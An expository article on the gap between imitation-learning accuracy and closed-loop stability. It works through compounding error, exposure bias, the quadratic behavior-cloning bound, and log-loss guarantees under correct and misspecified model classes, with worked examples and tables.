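# The gap between learning and control: why accurate next-step prediction does not guarantee stable behavior

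## What it means to predict well and to act stably

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a system a behavior from recordings of someone else performing it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and text generation among its applications. During training, the system predicts what the person did next, given what the person had seen up to that moment. Its builders then put it in the person's place, where its own outputs help determine what it sees. A system can predict very well and still behave badly once it is acting on its own. "Learning–control gap" is a descriptive name for that difference. Researchers more often use the terms compounding error, covariate shift or exposure bias, depending on which part of the problem they mean.

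### A van and a sentence

Around 1990, a small neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van by imitating a person's driving. Pomerleau describes the procedure in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove for about five minutes at roughly four miles an hour. Software shrank the camera images to 30 by 32 pixels, fed them to the network, and adjusted the network to bring its output closer to the person's steering direction. Networks trained this way then drove by themselves at up to 20 miles an hour on dirt roads, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway.

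The network here is a policy, a rule that maps what a system has seen so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. The driver is the expert, the person or program whose recorded behavior is the training data. One run, image by image and turn by turn, is a trajectory, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, written T or H. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so half a mile at the van's top speed takes 90 seconds and has a horizon of 2,250. Training a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's actions on the expert's states is behavior cloning. (A state is the situation at one step: here, where the van is and which way it points.)

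Pomerleau saw that because the person steers down the center of the road, the network never gets an image from a van that has drifted toward the edge and needs to come back. But the network will sometimes drift when it drives. He therefore shifted and rotated each image in software to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be as much as 1.25 meters to one side or pointed as much as six degrees off course, and he corrected the steering answer to match. He could do this because he knew the camera's position and had a simple model of steering. The extra images gave the network new situations to learn from, which is different from making it more accurate on the old ones.

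Writing fits the same description. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word (strictly the next token, a word or a piece of one), and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. The usual training method, teacher forcing, gives the model the true earlier words as input at each position, never its own. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits the method to Williams and Zipser in 1989. If a training text reads "She was born in 1950 and turned thirty in 1980," the model's input contains 1950 when it predicts the last year, even if it would have predicted a different birth year. When the model later composes a biography itself, it may write 1960 by mistake and must then fit every later date to the wrong birth year. This mismatch between training on true histories and generating from self-produced ones is called exposure bias.

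Teacher forcing can look like a lazy shortcut, but *Generalization in Generation* (2019) traces it to maximum-likelihood training (choosing the model under which the data is most probable) and the chain rule of probability:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The probability of an actual text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the actual words before it rather than words the model generated. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the training score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. If all those conditional probabilities were exactly right, text sampled from the model would have the same distribution as real text. Likewise, if the van's imitator made no errors on the expert's states, it would never leave them. The gap arises because every real learner makes small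 errors, and these can grow into larger ones.

### Two averages

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define the two quantities at issue. Let π be the learned policy and ℓ(s, π) its loss in state s, which measures how far its action there departs from the expert's. Let d(expert) be the distribution of states the expert visits over a run, and d(π) the distribution of states π visits when it runs on its own.

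| | Over the expert's states | Over the learner's own states |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(expert) | E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π) |
| Needed to measure it | Recordings of the expert | Runs of π, plus the expert's answer in the states π reaches |
| Where it matters | Training | Use |

Both columns use the same policy and loss and differ only in the source of the states. The left-hand average is the on-expert error. Distribution shift, also called covariate shift, is a difference between the states seen in training and those encountered in use.

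Training measures the left-hand average because it is the one that can be computed from recordings. Ordinary statistical learning theory covers the same quantity. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, note that under standard results, on-expert error can fall in proportion to n^(−α) as the number n of recorded trajectories grows, with α between 0 and 1. These results cover new trajectories from the same expert but give no guarantee for the trajectories the learner produces in use.

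Ross and colleagues give two reasons why the right-hand average is hard to minimize directly. First, nobody can compute d(π) when the system's dynamics are unknown and complex, so one has to run the policy and observe which states it reaches. Second, every change to the policy changes the distribution over which one is averaging. The usual assumption that training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution therefore fails, and the optimization becomes non-convex (it may have many separate minima) even when the loss itself is convex. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) describes how small mistakes by a policy trained on the left-hand average alone can accumulate and carry the system into regions absent from training, where its deviations become larger still.

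A passenger cares more about execution error than about either average. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines execution error as the difference in expected cost between the learner's runs and the expert's. A policy can disagree with the expert at every step and still have an expected cost no higher than the expert's.

### A system with one number in it

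Control engineers distinguish between closed-loop and open-loop systems. In a closed loop, each action changes the next input, and the next action depends on that input. In an open loop, the system's outputs do not affect its next inputs. Scoring a driving network on recorded images is an open-loop test, since image 501 is the same whatever the network outputs for image 500. Actual driving is closed-loop. Teacher forcing is open-loop in this sense, and free-running generation is closed-loop.

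A system is stable if the effect of a small disturbance dies out over time. Some definitions are weaker. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site of a control textbook, requires only that bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Shi (2006), in *What is a stable system?*, distinguishes systems that stay near an equilibrium when started near it from systems that converge to it. The stronger property, convergence, matters for the arithmetic below.

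Take a system whose state is a single number x, say the van's distance from the center line, with u as the steering correction:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), starting from x(0) = 0.01

Without steering, the distance grows by 20 percent a step. The expert plays u = −0.25x, which gives x(t+1) = 0.95x(t), so the distance shrinks by 5 percent a step. The learner's response is slightly weaker, u = −0.15x, which gives x(t+1) = 1.05x(t). Zhang and colleagues give the general rule in a primer on control appended to their paper. A linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) under feedback u = Kx becomes x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t), and it is stable exactly when the spectral radius of A + BK, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Here x is a single number, so the spectral radius is the size of the multiplier, which is 0.95 for the expert (stable) and 1.05 for the learner (unstable).

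| Step | Expert's state | Learner's state | Learner's action error at the expert's state | Learner's action error at its own state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.0036 | 0.027 | 0.00036 | 0.0027 |
| 50 | 0.00077 | 0.11 | 0.000077 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.00006 | 1.3 | 0.000006 | 0.13 |

In any state x, the two policies differ by 0.1x. On the expert's states, this difference never exceeds 0.001 and shrinks as the recording goes on, averaging about 0.0002 over the first 100 steps. On the learner's own states, it averages about 0.026 over the same 100 steps, about 130 times as much. An engineer who measured the error only on the expert's states would miss this larger error.

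The average error gets smaller because the expert steers well enough to keep x close to zero, where any two gentle steering rules give nearly the same action. Relative to the size of the action, the learner's error is large and constant, because its correction is always 40 percent too weak. A longer recording would add more states near zero and lower the average further. A short closed-loop trial might not expose the fault either, since the van is still less than 0.03 from the center line after 20 steps.

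Suppose a second learner uses u = −0.35x. It also differs from the expert by 0.1x in every state, so its on-expert error equals the first learner's. But its multiplier is 0.85, so it returns to the center faster than the expert does. The two learners have identical training loss, yet the first leaves the road. For rules of the form u = −kx, the system is stable when k lies between 0.2 and 2.2, and the absolute prediction error doesn't show which side of 0.2 a learner's k falls on. Locating that boundary requires the number 1.2, which is a property of the van and the road, not the driver.

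Accurate prediction is mostly enough for good control if the learner's own closed loop is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that execution error is then at most a fixed multiple of the total action error on the expert's states, however long the run, provided that neither the cost nor the policy changes too steeply with the state. For the learner with k = 0.35, their formula gives a multiple of about 16. The learner with k = 0.15 does not meet the stability condition, and no fixed multiple bounds its execution error for runs of every length. Stability of the *expert's* loop does not give the same guarantee. Zhang and colleagues assume a stable expert throughout, but errors in their setting can still grow exponentially, because an imitator that destabilizes the system acts as an ever-larger disturbance.

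In this example, even the learner's weak feedback works far better than none. If someone recorded the expert's 100 steering corrections and replayed them without feedback, starting the van at 0.0101 instead of 0.01, the difference of 0.0001 would grow by 20 percent a step and exceed 8,000 by the end. But feedback has to suit the system, and FBSwiki lists instability among the problems that badly used feedback can cause.

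The example is artificial in that it assumes the learner's error. With noiseless data, the learner could work out the expert's rule exactly from a single recorded pair, state 0.01 and action −0.0025. Real states have many dimensions, and an expert's ordinary runs may vary very little in the directions in which errors grow. Zhang and colleagues study adding noise to the expert's actions for this reason.

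Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained a network of 100 units to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network that could already do a simple control task, pushing a mass to a target position. They tested the student in closed loop throughout training. Its closed-loop loss improved at first, climbed to a sharp peak, and later recovered with only a minor improvement in imitation. Over the whole of training, the imitation loss fell by roughly one order of magnitude and the closed-loop loss by four. In this one network on one task, closed-loop performance could get worse while imitation improved. The training inputs were random noise rather than the teacher's own trajectories, so this is not behavior cloning in the strict sense.

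### Three questions that are easy to run together

How errors accumulate depends on the horizon, the dynamics and the loss used in training. Ross and colleagues cite a worst case in which mistakes grow with the square of the horizon, while Foster and colleagues find conditions under which training with log loss removes the dependence on horizon. In the example of the van with the 1.05 multiplier, errors grow exponentially.

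A model can also fail at the very first step, before errors accumulate, if it treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence as the actions in its training data. In recordings of a careful driver, braking is evidence of a hazard ahead, because the driver saw the hazard and then braked. When a policy brakes for no good reason, its braking is not evidence of a hazard. A model that has learned the correlation may treat the two cases alike, although setting an action from outside, written do(a), differs from observing it. Similarly, a precise date in a reference book suggests that the author looked it up, but a precise date that a model has just generated is not evidence that anyone did.

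An average error rate also doesn't show which decisions a policy gets wrong. At 25 decisions a second, a policy that errs once in 10,000 decisions errs about every seven minutes. An error at a junction may matter more than one on an empty straight road, but both count equally in the average. This would be true even if the average were taken over the states the learner itself visits, which would eliminate distribution shift.

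## How small errors add up when actions determine the next inputs

A policy that picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the expert's states makes about Tε mistakes on a T-step recording of the expert. When the policy acts on its own, one mistake can lead to a state where it makes more. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves an upper bound on how much worse than the expert the policy can then perform, and this bound grows with the square of T.

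### The quadratic bound

The theorem, in the form Ross and colleagues give it, charges each step a cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of running the policy π for T steps, and π* for the expert. Let ε be the probability that π and the expert choose different actions in a state drawn from d(expert). Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The difference J(π) − J(π*) is the execution error, and ε is the on-expert error, counted here as a share of wrong actions.

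To see why the bound holds, run the learner and the expert side by side from the same starting point, with chance events falling the same way for both. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the error rate from training still applies to the learner. Write ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_T for the probability of a disagreement at each step on the expert's states. The probability that the *first* disagreement comes at step t is then at most ε_t. From that step on, the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are T − t + 1 of those. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake might come gives

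J(π) − J(π*) ≤ ε₁·T + ε₂·(T − 1) + … + ε_T·1 ≤ T·(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

The last equality holds because the ε_t average to ε, so they sum to Tε. The result has two factors of T because an error can occur at any of T steps, and each error can lead to the loss of up to T steps.

The loss depends heavily on when the errors occur. If the risk is the same at every step, the first sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. It reaches the full T²ε only if all the errors fall on the first step. Suppose a policy errs once in 10,000 decisions over runs of 100 steps. If all its errors come at the start, one run in 100 goes wrong immediately and may lose all 100 steps, for an average loss of up to 1 step per run. If they all come at the end, the average loss is at most 0.01 steps. The on-expert error is the same in both cases. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem where the errors come at the start, with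 total cost (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. This is the expected cost if a run costs the full T with probability εT and otherwise costs the same as the expert's run.

The loss over a run cannot exceed T, so the theorem gives no information once ε reaches 1/T. Even below that point, a useful guarantee requires a very low error rate. For half a mile in ALVINN's van, the horizon T was 2,250 steps. If each steering choice is counted as right or wrong, the theorem guarantees an expected loss of less than one step only if the policy errs less than once in about five million choices. A van hardly needs an error rate that low, because a driver can correct most small steering errors a moment later, and the proof does not account for these corrections.

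### A missed quotation mark

Some tasks come close to the bound. Matti Kääriäinen found one in which a program labels a sequence with zeros and ones, and each label depends on the one before. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) states his result.

Small errors can add up when a classifier labels each word of a text as inside or outside quotation marks and the text uses straight marks, which look the same at both ends. Each word gets the same label as the previous word unless a mark stands between them, in which case the label switches. Suppose a classifier trained with the true previous label as input errs at one position in 100, either missing a mark or registering one that isn't there. If it is given the true previous label at every position, each error mislabels only one word. If it uses its own previous label instead, an error also makes every later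 label wrong until another error switches them back.

A word's label is wrong whenever the number of errors so far is odd. If errors occur independently at rate ε, the probability of this after t words is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. For ε = 0.01 that is 1 percent at the first word, 9 percent at the tenth, 32 percent at the fiftieth and 43 percent at the hundredth. Summing over all T words gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes:

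T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

| Error rate ε | Length T | Expected mistakes, true previous label supplied | Expected mistakes, own previous label | Bound: T²ε or T, whichever is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 1,000 |

With an error rate ε of one in 100 over T = 100 words, the classifier makes about 29 mistakes instead of 1. At lower error rates, it makes about half as many mistakes as the bound allows. Ross and colleagues call the bound tight because the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T²ε when ε is small. For long sequences, the number approaches T/2, the average from tossing a coin for each word.

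People often explain this kind of failure by unfamiliar inputs, and they are often right. Sokolov (2018), introducing such examples in lecture slides, attributes them to a learner that cannot recover from unseen situations. The quotation example, however, can fail on familiar inputs. If the words inside and outside quotations look alike, the classifier never receives an unusual input. It has seen plenty of zeros and ones, and it applies the switching rule as accurately after a mistake as before. But the rule works from the previous label, so when that label is wrong, the error carries forward.

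### Whether a mistake can be undone

A second theorem from Ross and colleagues takes account of what happens after a mistake. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. Let u be the most that the wrong action can add to the total cost. Let ε now be the learner's error rate on its *own* states, those in d(π). Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Suppose the learner takes the first t of T steps and the expert takes the rest. The expected total cost is J(π*) when t = 0 and J(π) when t = T. Increasing t by one changes the cost only if the learner and the expert disagree at the added step, and a disagreement adds at most u. Disagreements occur at an average rate of ε on the learner's own states, so J(π) exceeds J(π*) by at most uTε.

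Equally accurate steering can lead to very different losses on different roads. Suppose a car makes one wrong steering choice in every 1,000 on a run of 1,000 steps. On a road with wide, flat shoulders, a good driver can get back into the lane after losing, say, 5 steps. Then u, the most that one wrong choice can add to the loss, is 5, and the expected extra loss is at most 5 steps. On a road along a cliff edge, one wrong choice can lose every remaining step, so u can be as large as 1,000 and the bound allows the loss of the whole run. The expected loss is somewhat smaller. If the car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going over the edge at each step, it loses about 368 steps on average.

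According to Ross and colleagues, u stays small if the expert can return within a few steps to roughly the states it would have been in anyway. If u is as large as T, the bound is again T²ε, but with ε measured on the learner's states. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the quadratic theorem in that form. This version is correct but easier to satisfy than the original, where ε is measured on the expert's states.

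Cloning can be unsafe even where mistakes are easy to fix, because u describes what the expert could do after the learner's mistake, and the learner may not know how to do it. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which one state costs nothing and every other state costs 1. The expert can return to the good state from anywhere with a single action, so u is 1. But the expert never leaves the good state, so its recordings contain no example of the return. A cloned policy that leaves the good state may never return, and its extra cost can still grow as T²ε. Its error rate on the states it visits is then far above ε, and the uTε bound, though still true, doesn't help anyone who has only the expert's recordings.

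DAgger is a method that asks the expert for the right action in states the learner reaches. If recovering from a mistake takes k steps, DAgger can keep the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's to the order of kTε. No method can prevent the gap from growing on the order of T²ε if recovery is impossible and the learner cannot imitate the expert perfectly.

The same calculation applies to the quotation example. If the expert knows the true label of every word, a wrong label costs only one mistake, because the expert would label the next word correctly, so u is 1. The damage appears in ε instead, because the classifier disagrees with this expert on 28.7 percent of the words when it runs by itself. uTε is then 28.7 mistakes, exactly the number in the table.

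### Easy, Goldilocks and hard

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the policy class being trained contains the expert's policy and whether the expert's recordings cover the states the learner will reach. They assume unlimited data to keep the focus on accumulating error.

In the easy regime, the class contains the expert. Enough data then drives ε to zero, which makes T²ε zero for a run of any length.

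In the other two regimes it does not, a case of misspecification, so some error remains no matter how much data there is. What the authors call the Goldilocks regime is the milder of these. Here the expert visits every state the learner reaches, and often enough that no state is more than C times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's. An error rate of ε on the expert's states can then be at most Cε on the learner's, and putting this into the second theorem gives

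J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

For a run of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.0001, C = 10 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 5, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound alone. The benefit disappears once C times u exceeds T. Spencer and colleagues also prove that a good simulator can remove the factor C without querying the expert again. The simulator shows which states the learner reaches, and training then gives more weight to the recorded examples from those states. This requires such examples and good estimates of the weights.

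In the hard regime, the learner cannot copy the expert exactly and can reach states the expert never visits. C is then infinite, and reweighting the expert's data cannot help because the data contains no examples from those states. The error from cloning can grow quadratically with the number of steps, and avoiding this requires an expert who will say what to do in the states the learner reaches.

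Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime, but their experiments couldn't test this because the standard benchmarks turned out to be easy. They trained policies on 25 expert trajectories and averaged the results over seven random seeds. The cloned policy matched the expert's perfect score of 500 on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart. It scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. It did worst relative to the expert on Ant, a four-legged robot, with 3,353 against 4,186, though both scores varied widely between runs. Earlier papers had reported weak results for cloning, but Spencer and colleagues say that better optimization and different model classes gave reasonable ones.

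They blame the benchmarks, which they consider too simple to show the compounding errors that engineers see in self-driving cars. This is partly right. The experts in these tests were neural networks trained by trial and error in the same simulators, and another neural network can plausibly copy such an expert. A human driver who reacts to something outside the camera's view is much harder to copy. Still, the scores are evidence that long runs alone don't make cloning fail.

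### A worst case, not a forecast

The T²ε bound does not predict a particular system's likely performance. The theorem assumes that everything after the first disagreement may be lost, which is far too pessimistic for many tasks. It also counts actions only as the same or different. A learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative, even when errors grow exponentially as in the van example. Training with log loss can keep error from growing with the horizon.

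The example that Ross and Bagnell used to reach the bound assumes a learner that errs at rate ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that behavior cloning, given a single expert trajectory from that problem, would perform exactly as well as the expert. The example therefore shows how much damage a given error rate can do, but not that a sensible learner would have that error rate.

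Rajaraman and colleagues prove a limit on how well any learner can do with a given amount of data. With |S| possible states, a horizon of H and N expert trajectories, for every learner there is some problem on which its expected loss is at least of order |S|H²/N. This holds even if the learner can question the expert during N runs of its own. The hard problems contain states the learner never visited while gathering data. It has no data on what the expert would do in those states or where each action leads, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess adds loss for the rest of the run.

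Behavior cloning achieves the same rate, up to a constant factor, when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. So on the worst problems, a better way of learning from the same expert would not remove the quadratic growth. If the number of states stays the same, doubling the length of such a task requires about four times as many demonstrations to keep the guaranteed loss the same.

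Knowing the system's dynamics helps. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a method for a learner that knows in advance where every action leads. The learner copies the expert in states that appear in the recordings, and elsewhere chooses actions that bring the states it visits as close as possible to those the expert visited. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N, so doubling the length of the task requires roughly 2.8 times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound, rather than four times as many.

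## When training by log loss avoids the growth of error, and when it fails

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues start from the number of expert trajectories, n, and work out how much reward a learner loses in use after minimizing log loss on them. If the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, the lost reward need not depend on the length of the run.

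### From single steps to whole trajectories

Under a policy π, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product:

P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_H | s_H)

The factors written P describe the starting state and the effects of actions, and they are the same for every policy. Minimizing the summed log loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation over whole trajectories, as it is with text, even if the learner knows nothing about the dynamics.

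To measure how close the result comes to the expert, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over trajectories. For distributions P and Q it is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

with the sum running over all trajectories τ. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Let Π be the policy class, |Π| the number of policies in it, and π̂ the policy that training selects. If Π contains the expert's policy π*, then with probability at least 1 − δ

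D²(π̂, π*) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D²(π̂, π*) compares the trajectories that the two policies produce.

The proof of this bound compares each policy in the class with the expert's. If a policy is at squared distance D² from the expert's, the probability that it fits n independent recordings at least as well is at most e^(−nD²/2). Training always selects a policy that fits at least as well as the expert's, because the expert's is among the candidates. Summing the probabilities over all policies at squared distance above 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n gives at most δ, so training selects one of these policies with probability at most δ. The horizon H does not appear in the bound because each whole trajectory counts as one observation.

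With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0037.

### Why the horizon drops out

Let J(π) now stand for expected total reward, and R for the largest total reward possible in one run. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert would choose different actions at least once in a run. This probability is the same whichever of the two is acting, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. A disagreement costs at most R, so J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Rρ. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, ρ is at most 4D², and therefore

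J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R · D²(π̂, π*) ≤ 8R log(|Π|/δ) / n

For a task that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success rate of the learner in the example above is at most about 1.5 percentage points lower than the expert's. This holds for runs of 100 steps and 100,000 steps.

The T²ε theorem is still correct. Suppose a policy errs in 1 of every 10,000 expert states, and each run lasts 100 steps. If the errors are scattered, about one run in 100 contains an error, so about 100 of 10,000 recorded expert runs would contradict the policy, and training would reject it. If the policy instead gets every step wrong in one run out of 10,000 and makes no other errors, the recordings may not contradict it at all. A policy with this error rate can fit that much data only if its errors are concentrated in very few runs, and then they spoil only those runs. The older analysis of cloning multiplied the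 worst error rate the data allow by the worst damage per error, but the two don't occur in the same problem.

A learner that counts mistakes instead of summing log losses gets a similar guarantee if the class contains only deterministic policies and the learner makes no mistakes on the recordings. Foster and colleagues show that imperfect training does less harm with log loss, where the lost reward rises by about R times the excess in summed log loss per trajectory. But that sum runs over H steps, so if a fixed excess remains at every step, the total excess still grows with H.

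### What longer runs still cost

Whether the bound grows with H depends on the reward scale and on how much the steps share. Write L for the logarithm of the number of rules available at a single step. If the policy uses one rule throughout, log|Π| equals L. If it may use a different rule at each step, the class contains every combination of rules, and log|Π| equals HL. For a deterministic expert, the lost reward is then at most of the following order:

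| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R, whatever the length | RL/n | HRL/n |
| Reward up to 1 at every step, so R = H | HL/n | H²L/n |

The quadratic rate that Rajaraman and colleagues proved belongs in the bottom right cell because their policies may change from step to step. Most practical systems are closer to the left column. For example, a transformer, the usual network behind language models, applies the same weights at every position.

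In the bottom left cell, growth in proportion to H is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses reward of order H/n, even if it can question the expert during the learner's own runs and a single mistake is easy to correct. Such questions can still help in other problems. In another of their examples, the expert's first move is random and very hard to imitate, but any first move is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can ask about the second step needs only a handful of runs, while one that has only recordings must learn the complicated first move.

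Experts who vary their actions, as human writers do, are harder to match. The lost reward can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings, so halving it can take four times as many. With a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow with H², where H is the number of steps, even if the class has only two policies. If a whole text gets one pass-or-fail judgment, however, the bound still contains no H.

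### Tests on walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues varied the length of the run from 50 to 500 steps and kept the reward scale fixed. They used Walker2d, the simulated walker, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The expert was a neural network, and the imitator had the same architecture with fresh random weights. In Walker2d, the lost reward hardly changed with the length of the run. In BeamRider, it fell somewhat as runs got longer, possibly because longer recordings contain more examples, as the researchers suggest.

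These results support the theory under conditions chosen to favor it. The imitator has the same architecture as the expert, which guarantees that the policy class contains the expert. Walker2d has continuous actions, and the Hellinger guarantee cannot be achieved for a deterministic expert with continuous actions, so the good result there must depend partly on the task. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a bound of the same form after rounding the expert's actions to a finite set.

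On a third task, loss did grow with length. A small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets of three kinds in the right order, and for a fixed number of recordings it failed more often on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the class, log|Π|, which rises with H because longer sequences need a more complex expert. They show that the expert network's weights grow with H, which is only indirect evidence of complexity. But their explanation fits the theory, which guarantees independence from H only while the complexity of the class stays constant.

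They also checked whether a policy's prediction error on held-out recordings predicts its reward. During one Walker2d training run, log loss predicted reward well. With squared error, policies with nearly the same held-out error earned quite different rewards.

### When no policy in the class matches the expert

The guarantee needs a policy class that contains the expert, enough trajectories for the size of the class, and a limit on total reward. If every setting of a billion 16-bit weights counts as a separate policy, log|Π| is about 11 billion, and the bound is useful only with tens of billions of trajectories. Finer measures of complexity reduce this requirement. For a simple linear class with d parameters and n trajectories, the squared distance is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

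The guarantee no longer holds when the model class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the expert. A small language model, for example, may be unable to represent the larger one it imitates. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimizing log loss can then select a poor model even though the class contains a good one. The best model's squared distance from the expert may be at most ε², while the selected model's is of order ε²H, capped at a constant.

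For example, suppose a source produces a text of 1,000 tokens for each prompt, each a 0 or a 1. For 999 prompts in 1,000, each token is a fair coin toss. One prompt in 1,000 contains a special marker, and all the tokens after it are 1. The class contains two models. Model A gives 0 and 1 equal probability everywhere, so it is exactly right except after the marker. Model B is exactly right after the marker, but elsewhere it gives a 1 the probability 0.517 instead of 0.5.

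| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss per text, above the source's own | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the source | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| Largest possible difference in pass rate from the source, under any pass-or-fail test | 0.001 | 0.41 |

With enough data, training by log loss selects Model B, even though its squared Hellinger distance from the source is more than 130 times Model A's. A test that passes texts with at most 508 ones would pass about 70 percent of the source's ordinary texts but only about 30 percent of Model B's. Each marked text adds log 2 to Model A's loss at each of 1,000 tokens, or 693 in total. Even at a rate of one marked text in 1,000, this outweighs the loss from Model B's tiny error on every ordinary token. Squared Hellinger distance counts a badly predicted text only in proportion to how often it occurs, regardless of its length.

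If the texts are twice as long, both log losses double and training still selects Model B. Model A's squared distance stays at 0.002, while Model B's rises to 0.50.

Rohatgi and colleagues describe such failures by an approximation factor C, the smallest number for which a method can guarantee

D²(π̂, π*) ≤ C · (smallest D² in the class) + (an error that vanishes as n grows)

For log loss, C is of order H log W, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and a candidate's. C also rises with the required certainty that training succeeds. If a candidate can give probability zero to an action the expert takes, no finite C exists, because a single such action makes the candidate's log loss infinite.

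How closeness is measured also matters. Foster and colleagues show that log loss keeps its horizon-free guarantee if the best model is close to the expert in χ² divergence. This divergence is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the ratio of the true probability to the model's, minus 1. Model A is far from the expert by this measure, because the ratio is 2 to the power of 1,000 on marked texts.

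### What a better objective could achieve

The recordings contain enough information to avoid the growth with H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares candidates in pairs. For each whole trajectory, it converts the ratio of the two candidates' probabilities to a score between −1 and 1, so a marked text counts for at most 1 instead of 693, and the estimator selects Model A. Its approximation factor is constant at any horizon. But it is impractical for large networks, because it has to search for the strongest rival to every candidate and its score does not split into separate terms for each step.

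Less drastic fixes keep the per-step loss. One can train several policies on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among them. When the expert is itself a model, one can also mix the expert's probabilities into the learner's during training, so that no ratio becomes extreme. These changes remove the extra dependence on certainty and on W, up to logarithmic factors, but leave a factor of order H.

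Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no other per-step loss can guarantee a smaller order, even with unlimited data. Their lower bound covers any procedure that chooses the policy one step at a time, including some that query the expert. However, the proof uses a class with a separate rule for every step, unlike a transformer. The best model in that class has a squared distance from the expert of only 2^(−H), so even H times that value is negligible for long runs. The result therefore rules out a better general guarantee, but it does not show a case where every per-step loss does serious harm. The failure of Model B is serious, but it is specific to log loss.

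Even a fast algorithm of an entirely different kind probably can't reach the constant factor in general. Rohatgi and colleagues study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. They connect it to a problem from cryptography in which someone picks secret positions in a string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled with whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd, but some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers assume that no fast algorithm can tell such data from pure noise. Under a strong form of that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor for these models, or even one that grows more slowly than every power of H.

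The proof does not rule out a factor such as √H, and it does not cover a learner that sees the expert's full probabilities. For texts made of only two distinct tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at a time and reduces the factor to order H/K. For a text of 1,000 tokens and blocks of ten, the factor would be of order 100 instead of 1,000. The required computing time and data rise steeply with block size.

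### Whether the growth comes from the yardstick

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the approximation factor grows because closeness is measured by Hellinger distance. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over whole texts, which is the amount by which a model's expected log loss exceeds the source's own, and so is what training minimizes. By this measure, training by log loss comes within a constant factor of the best model in the class at any horizon H, apart from the error due to limited data. That error grows with H, and Xu and colleagues prove that the growth is unavoidable. They consider this a good trade because more data can reduce the error.

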